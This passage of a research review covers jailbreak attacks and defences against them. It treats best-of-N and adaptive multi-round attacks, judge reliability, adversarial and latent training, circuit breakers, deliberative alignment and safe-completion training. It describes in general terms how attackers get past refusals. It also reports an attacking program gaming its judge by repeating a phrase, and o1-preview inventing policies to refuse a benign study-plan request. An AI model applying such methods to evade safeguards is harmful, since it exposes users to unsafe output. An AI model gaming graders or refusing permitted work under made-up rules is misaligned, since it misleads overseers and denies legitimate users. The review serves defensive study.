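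The study also left out agents designed to fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on such agents are bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only a limited set of tasks, but because the study omitted them, it doesn't show that every possible defence against prompt injection can be broken.

### What repetition alone achieves

A defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail. Willison sums up the security engineer's view as "99% is a failing grade". In the contest, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people still got through.

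Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, so that each succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N = 1{,}000$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N = 1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. For $N = 5{,}000$ it is 99.3%. If the developer cuts $p$ to 0.0001, the attacker's chance after 5,000 tries falls to 39%, but 50,000 tries bring it back to 99.3%. Each tenfold improvement therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That may be enough if tries are slow, expensive or likely to get the user banned, but it helps little if a program can make each try for a fraction of a cent.

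Nguyen and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment on Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. When they sent each of 50 harmful requests once, the model gave no harmful answers. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording, at a common default temperature. The language model they used as a judge classified at least one answer as harmful for half the requests.

Real tries aren't independent, however, most simply because requests differ. If one request in ten has a success probability of 0.01 per try and the other nine never succeed, the average is still 0.001. But after 1,000 tries at each request, an attacker has obtained answers to almost exactly 10% of them, not the 63% given by the formula. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a pattern of this kind: some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others only rarely, and many not once in 100 tries. An average success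 rate is then a poor guide to any particular request, and more tries on those that keep failing may be wasted.

Variants of the same request also differ in whether they succeed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack in which a program makes many random alterations to a refused request and submits each version until one works. The paper found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the subject of the request, and the models could not distinguish successful variants from failed ones, so success seems to depend mostly on chance.

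Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes that luck with a "trap model", borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap until a random jolt carries it over a barrier. For a request $b$ and an altered version $a$, the probability of a harmful answer is

$$p_{b,a}=\min\big(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\big).$$

Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that every version of the request shares, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra barrier for one version, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. If $\alpha_b = 2$ and $T = 1$, a version with $\eta_{b,a} = 3$ succeeds with probability $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, while one with $\eta_{b,a} = 0.5$ succeeds with probability $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. Someone who keeps resubmitting the first version faces the same high barrier every time.

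An attacker who tries $N$ versions and samples $M$ answers to each therefore has two budgets, which aren't interchangeable in general. The expected success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big[\big\langle(1-p_{b,a})^M\big\rangle_a\big]^N\Big\rangle_b,$$

where the inner angle brackets average over versions of one request and the outer ones over requests. The familiar formula is still inside, but averaging over unequal requests changes the shape of the curve. The easy requests fall early, and progress then depends on harder and harder ones.

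The trap model's practical benefit is better forecasting. Earlier work had fitted a power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken falls as a fixed power of $N$. Biroli found that the power rises from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after hundreds. When fitted to at most 100 versions per request, the trap model predicted the unbroken share for two small Qwen models at up to 10,000 versions, typically to within about 25%. A rival method was off by a factor of roughly 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A previous study had also reported a sudden speed-up at high budgets. Biroli attributes this to the test set, because once only the hardest of 400 requests remains, the curve describes only that request. A tester who extrapolates from a short list of requests could easily mistake the speed-up for a property of the model.

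The model implies that if two systems have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more from request to request is weaker against an attacker with a small budget and stronger against one with a very large budget. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on which requests have the low barriers, and the model does not predict which those are.

Biroli tested only open-weight models with three to nine billion parameters. Most of the alterations added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which someone using a chat window cannot do, though a smaller test with altered characters gave the same structure. Biroli also modelled the attacker as learning nothing from one try to the next.

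### What an attacker learns between tries

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier rounds. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting support replies, while another tries to make it break a rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round in a fresh session with no memory of previous ones. Software checks for a specified failure, such as a protected password appearing in the output.

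Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles. When Jain and colleagues counted only the attacker's first round, success rates against the three defenders were 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%. Over 15 rounds they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising when the battles stopped. A benchmark that scored only one round would have missed nearly all of these successes. Their earlier abstract gave 8.3% to 19.0% for the same 15-round test.

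More rounds give attackers more chances as well as more information, so a separate experiment gave every attacker 15 attempts but let only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none. The gap is far too large to be chance, although attackers without memory could have a true success rate of several per cent and still win none of 36 battles. Repetition alone achieved very little in these scenarios, unlike in the best-of-N results, perhaps because the attacker had to find an argument suited to the defender's particular job.

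In another set of 54 battles per condition, attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against a defender that forgot each attempt and 31.5% of the time against one that remembered the conversation. A user who opens a new chat after every refusal also faces a defender with no memory of earlier attempts, unless the operator links the sessions.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of attacks word for word. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. This is direct evidence that fixed lists of attacks are weak tests, since a list collected from other systems mostly contains ways to break those systems. Transfer was also lopsided. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

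AI agents now improve attack methods themselves, as in these battles and in the reinforcement-learning and evolutionary searches of Nasr and colleagues. But the attacking models can refuse to write some attacks, so the benchmark may miss what a determined person would try. It also mainly tests planted instructions and leaked secrets, so its percentages don't measure the chance of obtaining, say, a weapons recipe.

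### When an answer counts as harmful help

All these success rates depend on which answers count as successes. Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer that was not a refusal, but an answer about explosives that contains nothing usable is a failure for the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce the result, the model's full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

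Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, uses 313 harmful questions with checkable answers. A language model reads each response, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0 because it sets "refused" to 1. A response that complies and is rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores $(0.5+1)/2 = 0.75$. A response that complies but has no useful content, and gets the lowest rating on both, also scores 0.

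To check the scores, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT. The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. In two experiments, models were significantly less able to respond to requests that had been rewritten in the way jailbreaks rewrite them. This limits attackers, since a jailbreak that spoils a model's coding ability is of little use for breaking into a website. It also means that a test that measures only compliance can overstate the danger.

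A high StrongREJECT score shows that safeguards failed, but it does not show that the attacker gained anything hard to find elsewhere. A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer within an hour.

Automated judges still disagree widely. Biroli had two of them label the same answers, and one labelled 4.4% unsafe while the other labelled 0.3% unsafe. When a person blindly checked flagged answers from one of the Qwen models, only 14% of those flagged by the judge that flagged more were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the other judge. Which judge is harsher can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack based on nested fiction, which succeeded on no requests according to a trained classifier and on 37.3% according to a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. For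 a different attack, which relied on translation, the classifier gave the higher success rate.

Even exact software checks require choosing what counts as an attacker win. Jain and colleagues counted 108 wins in their main test, but 152 under a broader rule that included protected text wherever it appeared. Some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to err, just as they give the attacker more chances to succeed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". Automated attackers also learn to exploit the judge. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program found that it could raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr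 and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand before counting it. Any study that reports the best result from hundreds of tries probably needs to do the same.

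## Training refusal to hold

Developers can further train a model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks. They can show it more refusals, attack it during training, alter the activations that lead to harmful text, or teach it to reason about the safety policy before it answers. All four approaches did well in early tests, but attackers have bypassed all of them.

### Examples and preferences

Plain refusal training starts from pairs of a harmful request $c$ and a refusal $r$. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

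$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid c)\big],$$

which makes each token of the refusal more likely after such a request. Developers mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything.

Preference optimisation adds an answer to avoid. For a harmful request, the preferred answer $y^+$ is a refusal and the rejected answer $y^-$ complies. For a harmless request that only sounds dangerous, the helpful answer is the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, minimises

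$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the copy.

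*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures what extra refusal training adds to a model that already refuses. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards refusals and away from harmful answers. Its general abilities barely changed, and it did better on five of six safety tests. On the sixth, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, the attack success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, so more practice at refusing one kind of request evidently doesn't guarantee better resistance to another.

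The effect on harmless requests also varied by model. Llama-3 still answered every harmless request in the test, but when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the older Llama-2-7B-chat, its compliance fell from 97.6% to 93.6%. GPT-4 had written these requests in the style of the harmful ones, so the test measures behavior near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, where false refusals are most likely.

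Wang, Qin and colleagues also found in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that refusal training generalises poorly to jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. But safety improved significantly when they sampled several answers to each request and kept the best, so the models could produce the right answer but didn't do so consistently.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. For a harmful request $x$ with the desired refusal $y$, the objective is

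$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid a(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the refusal a low probability. The inner step searches for the attack $a$ that makes refusal least likely, and the outer step changes the parameters so that the model refuses anyway. The attacker then starts again on the updated model. Nobody can search all possible texts, so developers have to replace the maximum with the best attack found by a program that is practical to run, and the model may learn to resist only the attacks that program finds.

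R2D2, the 2024 defence that trains against a gradient search for suffixes, also gave some protection against other attacks, but unevenly. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a version built on Mistral-7B. The same gradient search succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary Mistral chat model. Hand-written jailbreaks, which R2D2 had not trained against, succeeded on 14.2% instead of 77.4%. But an attack in which a language model rewrites the request succeeded on 59.9%, down only from 69.5%, and the random search adapted to R2D2 got past it every time.

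R2D2 also scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary Mistral chat model. Part of that gap probably existed before the adversarial training, because R2D2 started from a model with only supervised training. Zou and colleagues put the decline at "over 8%" in their text, but the two scores differ by 21%.

Searching through text is slow because tokens are discrete, and a program can't nudge a word slightly in the direction that weakens a refusal. Latent adversarial training nudges the activations instead. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network that turns a request into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into an answer. In the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues used, the attacker has a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$ in mind and finds

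$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

The developer then trains the model to refuse despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\big].$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance from overwriting the request. The attacker takes a step along the gradient, scales the disturbance back if it exceeds the bound, and repeats. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, but only at the positions of the request, so the model had to produce the refusal itself. Training against an untargeted attacker, which only tries to make the refusal less likely, gave comparable protection against some attacks and much worse protection against others.

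They combined this with a similar attack on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. To preserve Llama-3's ordinary behaviour, they penalised changes to its predictions on harmless conversations. The table compares the result with plain refusal training.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | Plain refusal training | With latent and embedding attacks |
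|---|---|---|---|
| Success when a language model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker fixes the answer's opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of a suffix found by gradient search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of such a suffix combined with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
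| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Training computation, relative to plain refusal training | – | 1 | 9 |

The latent method lowered knowledge scores by about two and a half points but gave broader protection. It took little compute by the standards of adversarial training, since R2D2 used about 36 times as many graphics-processor hours. On Llama-2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training.

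None of the attacks in the table is a text version of the disturbances used in training, so the protection did carry over to new attacks. Some of the remaining successes may not be real, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge flagged were false positives. They still found prompting strategies that broke the model when they searched by hand, though they describe the search as relatively difficult. The training limited the disturbance inside the network, but a user's prompt need not stay within that limit.

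### Rerouting harmful activations

Training with circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, disrupts the internal states that lead a model to write harmful answers. The idea is that many different prompts may lead to the same harmful answer, but the model must pass through certain states to write it. Disrupting those states should therefore block the answer whatever the prompt, without developers having to anticipate each attack.

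The method uses a set of harmful texts $x_s$ and a set of texts $x_r$ on which the model should behave as before. $x_r$ includes ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, which already refuses most plain harmful requests, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from $x_s$ and kept only the harmful answers, so that the model trains on the states it would be in after a successful jailbreak. They also added refusals to $x_r$ to preserve the model's existing refusal behaviour.

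Let $h_0(x)$ be the activations of the original, frozen model and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h_0(x_s)\cdot h_\theta(x_s)}{\|h_0(x_s)\|_2\,\|h_\theta(x_s)\|_2}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training pushes the harmful representation away from its original direction and stops pushing at a right angle. The retain loss penalises any movement on the other texts:

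$$\mathcal{L}_r=\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\|_2.$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r.$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so a model that starts a harmful answer may then produce incoherent text rather than a polite refusal.

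In the first tests, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. By comparison, R2D2 averaged 31.7%. When the attacker wrote the start of Llama-3's answer, success fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, as one would hope from a method that acts after a harmful answer has begun. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1% on both models.

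Zou and colleagues' method increased false refusals, which their claim that it works "without sacrificing utility" does not account for. In their test on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. Turning away nearly three times as many legitimate users, as on Llama-3, is a real drawback even if the model is as capable as before with everyone else. They also found that dropping the extra refusals from the training data made the model more robust but less capable, so a developer can still trade one for the other.

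The strongest form of the robustness claim held for about a month. The original tests had included an attack on the input embeddings, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack. Only someone with the model's weights can alter its embeddings directly, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to text attacks. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with adaptive text attacks.

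Zou and colleagues evaluated the method carefully, testing a wide range of attacks, including some that no chat user could carry out. But they chose its settings using a fixed list of attack prompts, and the attacks they ran came from earlier work on other models.

### Reasoning about the policy

The methods above train the model on labelled examples without showing it the safety policy, so it has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy directly to reasoning models. Unlike most models at the time, these write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

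OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives this model a request $c$ together with the part of the policy $s$ that applies to it, and the model produces reasoning $z$ that refers to the policy, followed by an answer $y$. A judge model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then removes the policy from the prompt and trains on what remains, in effect minimising

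$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(z,y\mid c)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad (z,y)\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s,c).$$

The policy $s$ helped produce the examples but isn't in the training prompts. To predict the reasoning well, the model has to learn what the policy contains and when each part applies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same judge rewards answers that follow the policy. No person writes the example answers, and the finished model doesn't need a long policy in every prompt.

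OpenAI's published example shows why this might help with requests in unfamiliar forms. A user asks in cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, notes that the user is trying to get round the policy, works through the relevant rules and then refuses. Encoded requests often got past GPT-4 in 2023, but a model that first rewrites such a request in plain words can apply what it learned about plain requests.

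In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 responded safely to 92% of a challenging set of harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that does not reason before answering. False refusals didn't increase: on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, o1 complied 94% of the time and GPT-4o 92.4%. The largest change was on harmless requests that combine text and images, where compliance rose from 48% to 96%, while the share of safe answers to harmful requests of this kind fell from 99% to 96%.

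The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports the jailbreak test results below. The first row shows safety against the most effective tenth of known jailbreaks for each request, a demanding measure. GPT-4o's scores on some of these tests differ from those in the o1 system card, possibly because OpenAI tested a different version of GPT-4o for that card.

| | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
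| Safety against the strongest known jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Safe answers to challenging harmful requests | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Average success rate of people in an open jailbreaking contest | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

The reasoning models scored about twice as high as GPT-4o against known jailbreaks. But o1-mini and o3-mini were hardly better than GPT-4o in the contest, where people could try any attack they liked. The larger o1 reduced the contest figure to 1.9%. The contest covered different topics and counted an answer as harmful only if OpenAI's own moderation filter also flagged it, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those for known jailbreaks. Still, the pattern looks much like that of earlier defences, which improved more against a fixed list of attacks than against attackers who adapt.

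The commentator thezvi anticipated this in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointing out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models without such training, and that new ones would target the chain of thought. Average scores on known jailbreaks are also too high to show much further progress. When OpenAI later scored o1, o3 and o4-mini by the plain share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, all three got 96% or 97%.

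These comparisons don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their general training and in whether they reason at all, so some of the gain may come from greater capability.

Reasoning about rules can also lead a model to refuse too much. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1, to artificial prompts. The monitor found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example from the o1 card, a user asked for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. In its reasoning, the model brought up academic cheating and compared the request to "doping", and it then refused.

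### Passing the reasoning on to other models

In OpenAI's version, a strong reasoning model generates its own training examples, but a developer with a weaker model may want to train it on a stronger model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well this works with open-weight teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The teachers wrote reasoning and answers with the policy in view, a guard classifier filtered these examples, and the students trained on the rest without seeing the policy.

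Larger teachers wrote safer examples, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also harmed their students' general abilities. When the 14-billion-parameter student learned from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%, presumably because it picked up the teacher's poor reasoning along with its caution. The loss was much larger than any caused by the earlier methods, so a developer can't assume that adding safety examples to a capable model's training is harmless.

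The students' safety was also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests on which a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The student's token probabilities were closer to those of the original model, before safety training, in the unsafe answers than in the safe ones, so the harmful behaviour seems to be left over from that model. Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage didn't remove the problem.

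They used this finding to choose among answers. For each request, the system generates eight answers, compares the student's activations at the end of each with the original model's, and returns the answer whose activations differ most. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, relative to generating a single answer. They call the loss in usefulness minimal, although their table shows scores falling by 7.6% on arithmetic problems and 11.4% on a knowledge test. They also report that the selection method stays effective against adaptive attacks. That result is encouraging, but it depends on an extra check while the model is running, and after training alone the model could still produce unsafe answers.

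The safety figures are harder to interpret because the same guard classifier filtered the training examples, supplied the reward during reinforcement learning and judged the final answers. A student could therefore score better partly by learning what this classifier accepts.

The best evidence from adaptive testing is thus fairly discouraging for R2D2 and circuit breakers, and incomplete for training on reasoning. OpenAI let people adapt their attacks in its contest, but it reported an average over users, which is weak evidence of what the most persistent users could do. Nasr and colleagues broke GPT-5 Mini, a later reasoning model, but they used planted instructions, so their result doesn't measure how often the model would help with a weapon.

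### A general disposition or a list of cases

Safety training that taught only a list of cases should fail against a new attack or a new kind of harm. R2D2 resisted several attacks it had not been trained against, but complied with most requests that a language model had rewritten. Circuit breakers generalised much better across attacks but less well across harms. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model's protection in the other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on broad illegal activity generalised better than training on cybercrime.

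Zou and colleagues argue that a developer needs to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not every input that might elicit them. A list of outputs may be better to depend on, because a company can at least try to write down the harms it most wants to prevent. Later adaptive attacks show that covering the outputs wasn't enough, possibly because a model can reach the same harmful content through internal states that the training examples didn't change.

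Deliberative alignment may generalise better, because a written rule covers cases that nobody thought to include. OpenAI reports strong generalisation to situations outside the training data. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, add worked cases to the written rules, as courts use precedents to interpret laws. thezvi doubts that rules amount to good judgement, and argues that the method helps a model avoid mistakes within a written framework but does nothing if the model has the wrong goals or was given the wrong framework. The refused study plan fits this worry, since the model applied a rule it had made up.

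The repeated samples suggest that the models learned something between a disposition and a list. Pathmanathan and Huang's student models, like the models of Wang and colleagues, could often respond safely to requests that had once drawn an unsafe answer. What they learned applied beyond the training examples, but only as a tendency. If a model answers a certain request safely five times in eight, a developer can reasonably say that it has learned the safe response. But a user who asks three times, with independent answers, gets at least one unsafe answer with probability $1-(5/8)^3$, or about 76%.

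More training can raise the five-in-eight rate, and a developer should check whether it does so everywhere or only near the training examples. The developer can leave a whole class of attack and a whole category of harm out of training, then sample many answers from each and let a red team adapt to the finished model. This would tell the developer more than new prompts of a familiar kind, which can't show whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

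## Safe completion: judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment taught OpenAI's o1 and o3 models to reason about the safety policy, but they still either complied or refused. Their choice depended largely on what the user's intent seemed to be, and users can disguise their intent while asking for the same thing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrated this problem with two requests to o3.

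Two requests to o3 asked for the same figures on setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other asked more bluntly how to light the material, and o3 classed it as a request for weapons instructions and refused in one sentence. Neither request mentioned a purpose, and the material is common in fireworks, so either user might have been planning a licensed display or building a bomb. A strategic user who was refused would only have had to rephrase the request to get the figures.

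Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that safety training should judge the answer. A reader can usually see whether an answer contains working instructions, but often can't reliably tell from a prompt what the user intends. Their method, safe-completion training, rewards the model for the most helpful answer the policy allows. OpenAI used it in GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 withheld the figures even from the user with the engineering-style request. Instead, it referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

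### How the training works

The supervised stage follows deliberative alignment, but OpenAI changed the instruction that produces the training examples. The model now picks one of three response modes instead of deciding whether to comply or refuse. It answers a harmless request directly. If the policy restricts a subject without ruling it out, the model gives a safe completion, with general guidance but no operational detail. If it can't safely meet even part of the request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

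Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mark borderline or minor ones. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

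$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into modern cars, and the model produces four candidate answers. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions for stealing a particular model | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
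| The same overview with extra detail, some of it just over the policy's line | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The product rules out the worst answer however helpful it is, and it gives the model a reason to do better than a bare refusal. But the highest reward goes to an answer that breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, which would mean choosing the answer $y$ to a prompt $c$ that solves

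$$\max_y\; h(c,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(c,y)=1.$$

That rule would pick the third answer. When the two scores are multiplied, a fully helpful answer with a minor violation beats a fully compliant one whenever its safety score is higher than the compliant answer's helpfulness score. The incentive to leak is therefore strongest when the best permitted answer isn't very useful, as often happens when a dual-use request is for exactly the details the policy withholds.

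The product can also favour risky answers. If a style of answering produces fully helpful answers with no violation 70% of the time and severe violations the other 30%, its average reward is again 0.7, which is higher than the reward for the careful overview. Training would favour that style unless the model could learn to tell the two outcomes apart.

A developer could penalise violations more heavily, for instance by rewarding $h \cdot s^2$, which would bring the fourth answer down to 0.49. Giving every violation a score of zero would be stricter still, but then an answer that already broke the policy would lose no further reward by including the most dangerous details. With graded scores, a minor violation earns more than a serious one, so training still pushes the model towards less harmful mistakes. OpenAI hasn't published the scores its reward models gave during training, so outsiders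 can't tell how often a minor violation actually scored highest.

### A new threshold in the policy

OpenAI rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour at the same time. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which an answer reaches if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A grader checks the answer for step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting help, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing. The model may give general information about how criminals work, so when asked about the most effective strategies of car thieves, it gives a broad overview of commonly known methods.

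The policy change makes the GPT-5 results harder to interpret. The model may be more helpful partly just because the new rules allow general answers where the old ones required a refusal.

Intent still matters under the new policy. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else. This is sensible for people in distress or in a rage, but it does little against a strategic user, who can leave the purpose out. Stopping that user depends on limiting what the answer may contain.

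### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the first, a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else as equal as they could. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the controlled experiment isolates the effect of the training method.

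The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe under the policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also improved safety on dual-use prompts but made little difference on the other two kinds. The gain on malicious prompts in the production pair may therefore come more from GPT-5's other improvements.

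On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say the extra failures were probably low in severity. That would fit their other results, but a reward that tolerates minor violations could also be expected to produce such failures.

Helpfulness rose in both pairs. In the controlled pair, it rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on the four-point scale. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to a refusal. Some researchers wouldn't count such an answer as help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, defines refusal to include safe completions that change the subject.

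The evidence on severity is more persuasive. Yuan and colleagues had a model rate the likely harm of the unsafe answers without showing it the policy. On 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completion also had less serious failures. On the biology prompts, though, the two controlled models were about equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by half a point.

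People also rated the answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. They applied their own idea of safety because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| Human ratings | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
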